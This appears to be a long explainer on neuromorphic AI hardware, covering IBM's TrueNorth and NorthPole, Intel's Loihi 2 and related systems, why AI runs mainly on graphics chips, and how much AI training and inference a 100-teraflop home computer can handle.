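Diehl and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network and then converted it into a spiking one, which represents numbers by how often its neurons fire. The network rated how positive or negative a word was on a scale from 1 to 9. They trained it on 4,000 words and tested it on 500 others, measuring how well its ratings correlated with people's. They then simulated the spiking version for different lengths of time.

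| Version of the network | Correlation with full-precision weights | Correlation with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.661 | 0.408 |
| Spiking, 0.01 seconds | 0.279 | 0.310 |
| Spiking, 0.1 seconds | 0.544 | 0.380 |
| Spiking, 1 second | 0.651 | 0.392 |

With full-precision weights, the spiking network nearly matched the original, but it needed one second, or 1,000 of TrueNorth's ticks. Reducing the weights to four bits, as the chip required, hurt performance far more than switching to spikes did. The converted network used just three of the chip's 4,096 cores, and the researchers estimated that it would draw less than 50 microwatts.

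Even four-bit weights required a workaround. Each input went to the core on four lines of different types, so 64 inputs filled all 256 lines. Switching the four synapses on or off in different combinations gave 16 possible weights. In *Understanding the Design of IBM Neurosynaptic System and Its Tradeoffs*, Cheng, Wen and colleagues describe another way to get more precision by using more of the chip, which is to run several copies of a network whose weights average out to roughly the right values.

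IBM's own researchers had more success by applying the chip's limits during training. In *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016) restricted each weight to –1, 0 or 1. On the chip, each signal arrives on two lines, one with a weight of +1 and the other –1. Switching on one synapse or neither gives the three values, but using two lines per signal halves the number of separate inputs a core can take, to 128.

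Training such a network is difficult because the standard method, backpropagation, works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. A neuron that outputs only 0 or 1 usually doesn't respond to a slight change at all. The researchers dealt with this in two ways:

- They pretended that the neuron's output changes gradually near the threshold. The slope they used was max(0, 1 – |r|), where r is the neuron's adjusted total input, so a neuron close to firing had the most influence on training.
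- They kept a precise hidden value for every weight and let training adjust it slightly each time. The network itself used a rounded version. For instance, a weight of 0 became 1 only when its hidden value reached 0.6, and went back to 0 only when the value fell to 0.4.

After training, the researchers copied only the rounded weights to the chip. The neurons' stored values returned to 0 after every tick, so nothing carried over from one image to the next. Each layer of the network processed an image in one tick and then started on the next, so the chip could finish one image per tick.

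### Image recognition in 2016

Esser and colleagues tested this method on eight standard datasets, five of images and three of speech. The table shows the image results. The team measured the one-chip figures on real hardware but only simulated the larger networks, which needed up to eight chips.

| Dataset | Best comparable result elsewhere | One chip | Largest simulated network | Images a second, one chip | Milliwatts, one chip |
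|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 91.7% | 83.4% | 89.3% | 1,249 | 204 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 65.4% | 55.6% | 65.5% | 1,526 | 208 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 2,526 | 257 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.5% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 1,615 | 201 |
| Flickr-Logos32 (company logos) | 93.7% | 85.7% | 90.4% | 1,775 | 172 |

The chip ran faster than its usual 1,000 ticks a second, so it could process more than 1,000 images a second. It used more than 70 milliwatts but was still very efficient, processing about 6,100 images a second per watt on CIFAR-10.

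The accuracy was good for such coarse weights, but the percentages understate the gap between one chip and the best comparable systems. The chip made twice as many mistakes on CIFAR-10 and more than six times as many on traffic signs. The comparison also left out systems trained on altered copies of the images, such as mirror images, which is a common way to improve accuracy.

All these images were only 32 by 32 pixels. The power figures exclude the camera, communication with the chip, and the network's first layer, which turned each image into spikes before it reached TrueNorth. A complete device would need more power, though how much more depends on the application.

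Using several chips improved accuracy but was much less efficient. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* reports that multi-chip boards processed 430 to 1,330 images of this size a second on 0.89 to 1.5 watts. That is 360 to 1,420 images a second per watt, less than a quarter of what a single chip achieved on CIFAR-10.

### LeCun's criticism

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook at the time, called TrueNorth "very limited in many ways" in an email quoted in John Markoff's New York Times report, *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (2014). He thought its test, detecting pedestrians and cars, "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning". He accepted that special chips for neural networks could be useful, but doubted that IBM's design would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors.

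Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, disagreed and compared TrueNorth to the first transistor. His comparison is about what later chips might do and doesn't defend TrueNorth's own performance.

LeCun made a more specific objection the following year. According to the blog post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015), he told an audience that spiking networks had not done well on standard machine learning datasets and had not beaten any existing benchmark. The blogger replied that LeCun himself had worked on convolutional networks for two decades before they beat any benchmarks. Poor early results were therefore weak evidence that spiking networks would never succeed, but they gave engineers little reason to choose a spiking chip at the time.

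The 2016 results resolved much of the complaint about benchmarks, since TrueNorth now had respectable scores on standard datasets. In one case it beat the earlier record: on a test of whether a noisy recording contains speech, a single chip scored 95.4 percent, up from 95.0 percent, and used only 26 milliwatts. But the image tests were much easier than ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that was a leading benchmark. Hunsberger and Eliasmith (2016) trained spiking networks on ImageNet in *Training Spiking Deep Networks for Neuromorphic Hardware*, but they claimed a record only among networks of similar spiking neurons.

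LeCun's doubts about the design itself were harder to answer. Esser and colleagues got their results by running convolutional networks, LeCun's speciality, on a chip that IBM had specified in 2011, before those networks became popular. They reasonably took this as evidence that the chip was flexible. But their method used each neuron as an on/off switch and cleared its stored value after every tick, so the timing of spikes carried no information. The results therefore did not show any benefit from spiking itself. The researchers also did not compare TrueNorth's speed with that of a graphics card.

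Spikes have a clearer advantage when the input already arrives as spikes. An event camera, for example, sends a signal only when a pixel changes in brightness. *Application of Event Cameras and Neuromorphic Computing to VSLAM* describes a 2017 system that connected one to a TrueNorth chip and recognised ten hand gestures with 96.5 percent accuracy. The system took a tenth of a second to recognise a gesture and used 0.18 watts.

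LeCun had worked on neuFlow, a design for running convolutional networks with conventional arithmetic. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (Indiveri and Liu, 2015) reports that simulations of a neuFlow chip predicted 320 billion operations a second on 0.6 watts, or about 530 billion a second per watt. These figures were not measured on a physical chip, neuFlow's operations are not the same as TrueNorth's, and LeCun had a stake in the rival approach. Still, neuFlow supports his view that a chip could run neural networks efficiently on ordinary images without imitating the brain's spikes.

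## Why does AI not run on neuromorphic chips?

AI runs on graphics chips rather than neuromorphic ones mainly because spiking networks are hard to train and chips that keep all their memory beside their computing units can hold only small models. Graphics chips also had a long head start in software and sales, which makes it hard for any new design to compete. IBM's engineers kept the nearby memory in their next chip, NorthPole, but dropped the spikes.

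### Spikes are hard to train

Backpropagation, the standard training method, is poorly suited to neurons that either fire or don't. Esser's team at IBM worked around this for TrueNorth by treating the output as if it changed gradually. This works reasonably well, but it is an approximation, and the errors can build up as the calculation passes back through many layers.

Training a spiking network also takes a lot of memory. A neuron's stored value carries over from one tick to the next, so whether it fires now may depend on a spike that arrived hundreds of ticks ago. To trace an error back to its source, the training program has to record the state of every neuron at every tick. For a network with a million neurons and four bytes per neuron, a run of 1,000 ticks takes 4 gigabytes for a single training example. Esser's team avoided keeping these records by clearing the stored values after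 each tick, but then the timing of spikes could no longer carry information.

The program also has to work through the ticks in order, since each one depends on the one before. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, don't have this restriction in training because the whole training text is known in advance. A graphics chip can therefore work on thousands of words at once.

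Brains clearly learn without the form of backpropagation engineers use. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) points out that deep networks rely on global updates while brains rely on local ones, and that scientists still don't understand well how local changes add up to useful learning. The learning core IBM built under SyNAPSE used a local rule based on spike timing. Such a rule is easy to build into a chip because it uses only information already at the synapse, but that information doesn't include whether a change will improve the network's final answer.

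### Graphics chips are good at dense arithmetic

A spiking chip saves work by skipping silent neurons. How much it saves depends on how often the neurons fire and how many ticks the network needs to reach an answer:

additions compared with an ordinary network = share of neurons firing per tick × number of ticks

If 5 percent of a spiking network's neurons fire at each tick and it needs 4 ticks, it does a fifth as many additions as an ordinary network of the same size does multiplications. If it needs 100 ticks, it does five times as many. An addition uses less energy than a multiplication, so a spiking network can do somewhat more operations without using more energy, but it still needs either very sparse activity or very few ticks.

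Graphics chips also process spikes inefficiently. Matrix multiplication lets the chip reuse each number it fetches, but spikes arrive irregularly, and each one may require a different set of connection strengths, which the chip uses once and then discards. A graphics chip simulating a spiking network therefore often gains little by skipping the silent neurons.

Ordinary networks become even more efficient when they serve many people at once. A graphics chip can read a connection strength from memory once and apply it to 64 users' requests. In a spiking network, each user's request would make different neurons fire, so the requests could share fewer of these reads.

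### Memory on the chip takes up a lot of space

Memory built into a processor is usually SRAM, which uses about six transistors to store each bit. The DRAM in separate memory chips uses one transistor and a capacitor, so it is much denser and cheaper per bit. Designers who put all the memory beside the computing units therefore gain speed but lose capacity.

This limit is severe in NorthPole, which has 224 megabytes of memory on a chip of about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size that standard equipment can print. At six transistors per bit, that memory uses about half of the chip's 22 billion transistors. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre graphics chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of DRAM packaged next to it, more than 350 times as much.

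Engineers can spread a large model over many small-memory chips, but they have to buy enough chips for the whole model before they can run it. A graphics chip can hold a much larger model and serve fewer users at a time. HRL worked on dense artificial synapses under SyNAPSE to try to avoid this trade-off, but these would have required new devices that chipmakers did not mass-produce.

### The hardware lottery

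Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. This kind of hardware inertia keeps new designs out.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, including backpropagation and convolutional networks, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. Ordinary processors were too slow at the matrix multiplications these networks require, and graphics chips were far better at them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

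Engineers built special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. These machines had few buyers and little shared software, and each new version was expensive. General-purpose processors were also improving so quickly that a special design soon lost its advantage. If ordinary chips doubled in speed every two years, they would catch up with a special chip four times as fast after four years, and developing that chip might have taken two or three of those years.

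Hooker puts the cost of developing a next-generation chip at $30–80 million. All of IBM's SyNAPSE funding, about $53 million, falls within that range for one chip. Modha's group has received $225 million since 2008, which is less than NVIDIA's data-centre business now takes in in a day. A small group also has less room for mistakes. Modha (2026) writes in *False Positives and False Negatives* that sending a design to be manufactured is irreversible and that getting it wrong "costs a year and the budget".

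Existing chips also have a software advantage. NVIDIA released CUDA, its system for general programming on graphics chips, in 2007, and researchers have since built most of their tools on it. TrueNorth's users had to learn a new programming language and redesign their networks for the chip.

As chips become more specialised, unusual ideas can become harder to test. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard on capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition. These networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models that use diffusion, which gradually refines a whole passage, because today's chips favour transformers. It also notes that the hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort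 on methods that already work.

### How much does the lottery explain?

Hooker lists neuromorphic computing among the risky directions that struggle to get funding because they have no immediate commercial use. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. TrueNorth is a partial test, because it was built for spiking networks. Its best image results came from networks that ignored the timing of spikes, and those networks still made more mistakes than the best ordinary ones. So a lack of suitable chips was not the only problem.

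However, TrueNorth could only run networks that had already been trained. Researchers still had to train spiking networks on graphics chips, which were poorly suited to the job. Deep learning began to advance quickly when researchers got cheap machines for training, but spiking networks have had no equivalent. Hooker's argument is strongest here, because a better training machine might have led to better training methods.

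The success of TPUs, the AI chips Google designed for its own data centres, suggests that new hardware can overcome NVIDIA's head start. TPUs perform the same matrix arithmetic as graphics chips, so they can run the same kinds of network, and Google had enough work of its own to justify their cost. A company selling a neuromorphic chip has to persuade customers to change their networks as well as their hardware, which is much harder.

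Factories were less of an obstacle for IBM, since Samsung manufactured TrueNorth and GlobalFoundries made NorthPole using existing processes. Factories are a bigger obstacle for memristors and other new devices. Hooker reports that hardware based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop.

Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for promising hardware before it is widely available, which would help create a market for it. For neuromorphic chips, this would mean showing that a spiking network can do something valuable that an ordinary network can't do as efficiently. Without such a network, more funding for chips would not have solved the problem.

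### How NorthPole works

IBM introduced NorthPole in October 2023. According to StatNano (2023), Modha said that IBM developed it mainly to reduce TrueNorth's potential capital cost. He later told the journal PNAS, in an interview he excerpts on his website, that the team was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture.

The chip has 256 cores in a 16-by-16 grid. Each core has 0.75 megabytes of memory and a circuit that multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix. At 8-bit precision, a core does 2,048 operations per clock cycle, so at 400 million cycles a second the chip peaks at about 210 trillion operations a second. Halving the precision to 4 bits doubles the speed, and halving it again to 2 bits doubles the speed again. These are operations on whole numbers, so they aren't FLOPs.

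Before using the chip, engineers train a network on other hardware, reduce its precision and copy its connection strengths into the cores. The chip then runs the network in four steps:

1. The input enters a 32-megabyte buffer, which keeps the cores supplied with data.
2. Each core multiplies its part of the input by the connection strengths in its own memory.
3. Cores exchange partial results over four networks of wires on the chip, then begin the next layer.
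4. The final output leaves through the buffer.

The connection strengths stay on the chip while it runs. Together, its cores can read 13 trillion bytes a second from their memories, about seven times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 5090.

NorthPole therefore still resembles the brain in keeping memory near computation. IBM (2024) also describes the chip's low precision as brain-inspired. But NorthPole has no spikes and no neurons that build up a charge over time. It runs ordinary neural networks, so IBM no longer needs to train spiking ones.

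### The image results

IBM first tested NorthPole on ResNet-50, a widely used network for classifying photographs. The 2023 paper on the chip, *neural inference at the frontier of energy space and time*, reports that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule and 5 times as many per transistor as a graphics chip made with a similar process, with a delay 22 times shorter. Results were similar for Yolo-v4, a network that locates objects in images.

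The graphics chip in this comparison was NVIDIA's V100, according to StatNano. It is made on a similar 12-nanometre process, which makes it a good choice for comparing designs, because a newer process would give either chip an advantage. But the V100 came out in 2017, and by 2023 buyers could get much better graphics chips.

*Archives for 2024* (Modha, 2024) reports that a later version of NorthPole, for aircraft and other demanding settings, processed about 40,300 images a second on 65.9 watts, or 611 per joule. TrueNorth processed about 6,100 images per joule on CIFAR-10, but those images were only 32 by 32 pixels, while NorthPole's were 224 by 224. NorthPole therefore processed about five times as many pixels per joule, with a much larger network. Part of this gain comes from a newer manufacturing process, but there is no sign that IBM lost efficiency by giving up spikes.

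### The 2024 language-model results

*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the chip on a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly connection strengths). At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 1.5 gigabytes, so the team at IBM spread the model over 16 NorthPole cards. Each of the model's 14 main layers had its own card, and the output layer took two.

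The system served 28 requests at once and produced 28,356 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Each user waited about a millisecond per token, and the 16 cards together used 672 watts.

IBM's headline claim is that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an H100. That is true only when the H100 serves a single request at a time, as some of the team's other measurements show:

| Hardware | Requests at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens a second per watt | NorthPole's energy advantage |
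|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 NorthPole cards | 28 | 1.0 | 42.2 | – |
| One H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 72.7 times |
| One H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 times |
| One A100 | 64 | 20.1 | 8.0 | 5.3 times |
| One L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 19.2 | 2.2 times |

A graphics card has to read the whole model from memory to produce one token for a single request, but it can use the same read to produce a token for each of 16 requests. This alone reduces NorthPole's advantage over the H100 from 73 times to about 9 times. Its advantage over the L4, a low-power card for running trained models, is only 2.2 times.

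NorthPole was also faster than the L4, with a delay 47 times shorter. This may not matter for an ordinary chatbot, since even the L4 gave each user about 22 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Speed matters more when a program must generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it can act.

Other parts of the comparison favoured NorthPole. It used 4-bit numbers for nearly all its calculations, while the graphics cards used 4 bits for the model's parameters but 16 for the values passing through the network. The team could not find suitable software to run the graphics cards entirely in 4 bits. The team argues that NorthPole's advantage comes mainly from memory bandwidth and only secondarily from lower precision.

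The team also assumed that a graphics card uses the same power whether it serves one request or 64, and acknowledged that this may understate the cards' efficiency. The lower precision reduced accuracy only slightly, with NorthPole's version of the model scoring 0.292 on a programming test, compared with 0.300 for the original.

### A rack of 288 cards

In November 2025 IBM described a larger system. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, put 288 cards in a rack with ordinary air cooling. The number of cards a model needs rises quickly with its size:

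| Model size (parameters) | NorthPole cards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | Measured |
| 8 billion | 84 | Measured |
| 20 billion | 104 | Planned layout |
| 120 billion | 440 | Planned layout |

IBM ran its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 model on 84 cards. The system served 28 users at once, with a wait of 2.8 milliseconds per token for each user, and produced 10,341 tokens a second in total. The cards and their servers used 10 kilowatts, from which IBM estimated that a full rack running three copies of the model would use about 30 kilowatts. The low-precision version of the model averaged 56.8 across 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the original.

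Efficiency fell sharply with the larger model. Each card produced about 123 tokens a second, compared with 1,772 in the 3-billion-parameter test. Including the servers' power, the larger model produced about one token a second per watt, while Modha's figures for a rack running the smaller model work out to about 17.

The way IBM divided the larger model explains much of this drop. Each request passes through a chain of 81 stages, and the model can't start a user's next token until the previous one has passed through the whole chain. While the model is writing its answers, 28 requests can keep at most 28 of the stages busy. More users would keep more stages busy, but the cards store intermediate results for every user, and their memory is already full. Doubling the maximum length of text to about 4,000 tokens halves the number of users to 14.

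DeBole and colleagues did not compare this system with graphics cards. It therefore provides no evidence that NorthPole saves energy on an 8-billion-parameter model.

The largest AI models have trillions of parameters. With as many cards per parameter as the planned 120-billion-parameter layout, a one-trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700 cards in 13 racks, drawing nearly 400 kilowatts. At 4-bit precision, its parameters would take up 500 gigabytes, which would fit in a single server with eight H100s. The racks might produce tokens much faster, but few customers would want to buy 3,700 cards to run one copy of a model.

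"We can't run GPT-4 on this", Modha said of NorthPole in TweakTown's *IBM unveils NorthPole AI chip is 4000x faster than TrueNorth*, but he added that it could run many of the models that businesses need. NorthPole also can't train models. IBM used eight H100s to adjust the 8-billion-parameter model to low precision, which took up to two weeks.

### Modha leaves IBM

Modha led IBM's brain-inspired computing group from its founding in July 2004 until July 2026 and founded a startup in August 2026, according to his website. He has not announced what the company will make.

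IBM does not appear to have said who will lead the work now or whether it will develop a successor to NorthPole. In 2024 the group's plans included larger language models, models designed for the chip, and future chip designs. IBM has since built the larger language-model system, but in late 2025 it still called NorthPole a research prototype. Outside groups are still testing the chip. In June 2026 Modha linked to a report on flight tests of the chip from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre.

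### Larger spiking systems

Other groups have continued to build chips that use spikes. Intel's Loihi 2, introduced in 2021, is more flexible than TrueNorth. Its spikes can carry whole numbers instead of a single bit, its neurons are programmable, and it can change its synapses while running. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in Hala Point, which *Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry?* (Pereira, 2024) describes as the company's largest neuromorphic computer. In 2025 Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has more neurons than Hala Point.

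| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 64-chip TrueNorth system | 64 million | 16 billion | About 4 watts for the chips alone |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 watts |
| IBM's long-term goal under SyNAPSE | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 1,000 watts |

Hala Point has about a ninth of the neurons in IBM's goal but less than a seven-hundredth of the synapses. Both new systems have fewer synapses per neuron than TrueNorth, so their neuron counts make them look much closer to a brain than they are.

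SpiNNaker2 was developed mainly at Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester. Each chip has 152 small conventional processors and circuits for multiplying matrices, so it can simulate spiking neurons or run parts of ordinary networks. In 2024 Nazeer and colleagues used it to run a small language model whose units send signals only when their activation passes a threshold. The model matched LSTMs, which was an advance for neuromorphic chips, but transformers had overtaken LSTMs as the standard networks for language several years earlier.

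In 2025, Abreu and colleagues got a stronger result on Loihi 2 by adapting a 370-million-parameter language model that avoids most matrix multiplication. In preliminary tests, it produced up to three times as many tokens a second as transformers running on a small graphics chip for portable devices, and used half the energy. However, the model was less than a twentieth the size of the one IBM ran on NorthPole, and the tests did not compare Loihi 2 with a data-centre chip serving many users.

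Some much larger models use spikes but don't run on neuromorphic chips. SpikingBrain, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on graphics chips from the Chinese company MetaX. They calculated how much energy its spikes could save on suitable hardware but did not measure the saving on a spiking chip. The model is still evidence that spiking methods can work at a larger scale than neuromorphic chips currently support.

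Neuromorphic chips are a better fit for small, battery-powered devices. Innatera, a Dutch company, sells a spiking chip called Pulsar that processes sensor data. Its chief executive claims that the chip uses about 500 times less energy than conventional approaches, according to Cox (2026), in *Innatera’s Pulsar Delivers Brain-Inspired Computing to Power-Constrained Edge AI Devices*. In a doorbell, it extended battery life from three months to 18 by keeping the camera off until a radar sensor detected a person. Much of that sixfold gain for the whole device comes from switching off the camera. Pulsar also includes a conventional neural-network accelerator and an ordinary processor, so it doesn't rely on spikes for everything.

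### Could these chips make frontier AI cheaper?

Supporters of neuromorphic chips have a strong argument from physics. Moving data takes a lot of energy, and the brain, which hardly separates memory from computation, runs on about 20 watts. Modha believes better designs can save more energy than smaller transistors, and told PNAS that "Architecture trumps Moore’s Law". DeBole and colleagues add that many businesses need only small models, which suit chips like NorthPole. They also warn that individual data centres may need a gigawatt of power, so greater efficiency could let companies run more AI on the electricity available.

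Sceptics point to the long record of chips that looked promising but found few users. Around 2019, Silverton Consulting's *Are neuromorphic chips a dead end?* blamed persistent problems with scaling and software. Pulsar's makers have partly solved the software problem by connecting their tools to PyTorch, a standard program for building neural networks. Scaling is harder, because the largest language models need far more memory than these chips have. Graphics chips now also save energy in some of the same ways, such as using low precision and skipping multiplications by zero.

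Even a large energy saving might not make AI much cheaper. Suppose a data-centre chip costs $30,000, draws 700 watts and runs for four years, and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The electricity would cost about $2,450, or 8 percent of the price of the chip. A neuromorphic system that used almost no power but had a 10 percent higher price would therefore cost more overall. Saving energy is worth more when it also reduces spending on cooling and power equipment, or when electricity is scarce, but if one model needs hundreds of cards, the chips still have to be very cheap or very fast.

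A convincing test of neuromorphic chips would run a language model with at least 100 billion parameters that performs as well as the leading models of its size. An independent group would compare the full cost per token, including hardware and electricity, with that of current graphics chips serving as many users as they efficiently can at the same response speed. If the neuromorphic system were several times cheaper, AI companies would have a strong reason to change their software. The savings would apply only to running models. To lower the cost of creating them, a neuromorphic system would also have to train a competitive large model for less than graphics chips can. None of the language-model results on NorthPole, Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker2 involved training on the chip.

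## What AI can a 100-teraflop home computer train and run?

A 100-teraflop home computer can run language models about as capable as the world's best were six to twelve months earlier, but it can't train anything close to them. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take it about 6,700 years, and training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, would take about 160,000 years.

### How long training would take

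Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI also places GPT-3 above 10^23 FLOP, and its predecessor GPT-2 below.

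Dividing training compute by 10^14 FLOP/s gives the time a home computer would need if it ran at full speed day and night.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at full speed | Time at 40 percent of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | 1.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 100 years | 250 years |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 170 years | 440 years |
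| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,700 years | 17,000 years |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 21,000 years | 52,000 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 160,000 years | 400,000 years |

The figure for AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom, assumes about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, at roughly 4 billion FLOP per image. The last four figures come from Epoch AI, which labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative". Its firmer estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a home computer about 146,000 years.

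Epoch AI describes Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 may have used more compute, but Epoch AI's data don't include their training compute.

Better methods can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a gaming card, took about one-fortieth as much compute to train as GPT-4. But it scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while GPT-4 scored 31 percent, according to Epoch AI. A 100-teraflop home computer would still need 170 years to train gpt-oss-20b.

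Home computers are also falling further behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the speed of top graphics cards has grown about 30 percent a year. If both trends continue, the time a new home computer would need to train the latest frontier model will nearly quadruple every year.

### Realistic speed and memory

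Large training runs typically sustain around 40 percent of a chip's peak speed, so training takes 2.5 times as long as it would at peak speed. The last column of the table gives these longer times.

Using half precision can make up for most of this loss. An RTX 5090 peaks at about 210 teraflops when it multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits. At 40 percent of that peak, it would sustain 84 teraflops and take only about 20 percent longer than the full-speed times.

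Memory is a bigger problem. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter. Two hold the parameter in half precision and two hold the direction in which to adjust it. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past adjustments. GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters by Epoch AI's estimate, so training it would take about 29 terabytes of memory, as much as 900 RTX 5090s have combined. A single card would have to keep moving data to and from much slower storage, so training would take far longer than the table suggests.

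One RTX 5090 could train a model the size of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The parameters would take up 24 of the card's 32 gigabytes, leaving some room for intermediate results. In a year at 84 teraflops, the card could process about 290 billion tokens, almost as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. The trained model would probably be much better than GPT-2 but far worse than any current frontier model.

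Fine-tuning is more practical at home. It means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, after somebody else has paid for the original training. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes at most 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, or 80 minutes at 100 teraflops. To save memory, a program can leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones.

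Data centres are fast enough to make the original training practical. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Matching that speed would take about 26,000 home computers running at a full 100 teraflops. Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 such runs a month in late 2025, which would take 1.8 million home computers.

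### Memory bandwidth limits a single user

Running a trained model is much easier. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each. It occupies 15 gigabytes and needs about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A 100-teraflop computer has enough arithmetic for:

10^14 ÷ (6 × 10^10) ≈ 1,700 tokens a second

However, a language model writes one token at a time, and the card must read all 15 gigabytes of parameters for each one. The RTX 5090 can read 1.792 terabytes a second, so memory bandwidth limits it to:

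1.792 × 10^12 ÷ (1.5 × 10^10) ≈ 119 tokens a second

For a single user, the card therefore uses only about 7 percent of its 100 teraflops. A card with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would generate text no faster. The actual speed is below 119 tokens a second because the card must also read stored results from earlier in the text and never quite reaches its full bandwidth.

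The card would use more of its arithmetic capacity if it processed many requests each time it read the model's weights from memory, as data centres do. With 14 simultaneous requests, the memory and arithmetic limits would be about equal, but a household rarely has that many at once.

Arithmetic speed matters more when the model reads a prompt, because the card can process many tokens at once. Reading a 10,000-token document takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP, or six seconds at 100 teraflops.

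FLOP/s is therefore a poor measure of how fast a chip runs language models. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to its *Our latest work*.

### Lower precision and mixture-of-experts models

Storing parameters at lower precision makes a model smaller and reduces how much data the card has to read per token. Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the reading, because much of the network is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token.

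The table gives the limits for an RTX 5090 with one user, again counting 100 teraflops of arithmetic.

| 30-billion-parameter model | Size | Arithmetic limit (tokens a second) | Memory limit (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16 bits | 60 gigabytes | 1,700 | Does not fit |
| Dense, 8 bits | 30 gigabytes | 1,700 | 60 |
| Dense, 4 bits | 15 gigabytes | 1,700 | 119 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 4 bits | 15 gigabytes | 17,000 | About 1,200 |

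Memory bandwidth is still the tighter limit in every case. The mixture-of-experts model could in theory generate text ten times as fast as the dense one, but it needs just as much memory because the next token may use different experts. It is also usually less capable. Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models do better than dense models with the same number of active parameters, but worse than dense models with the same total number.

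The gain in speed also tends to be smaller in practice. *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists speeds for online services. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6 35B A3B writes 103 tokens a second, compared with 51 for the dense Qwen3.8 27B. These services use different hardware and share it among many users, so their speeds are only a rough guide to a home machine's.

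Mixture-of-experts models have another advantage at home, because a computer can keep some of the experts in its ordinary memory. A desktop PC can read roughly 90 gigabytes a second from that memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a dense model with 120 billion parameters would require reading 60 gigabytes per token, which limits it to 1.5 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size with 5 billion active parameters would require reading only 2.5 gigabytes per token, for a limit of 36 tokens a second. This makes much larger models usable at home, if the owner can afford the memory.

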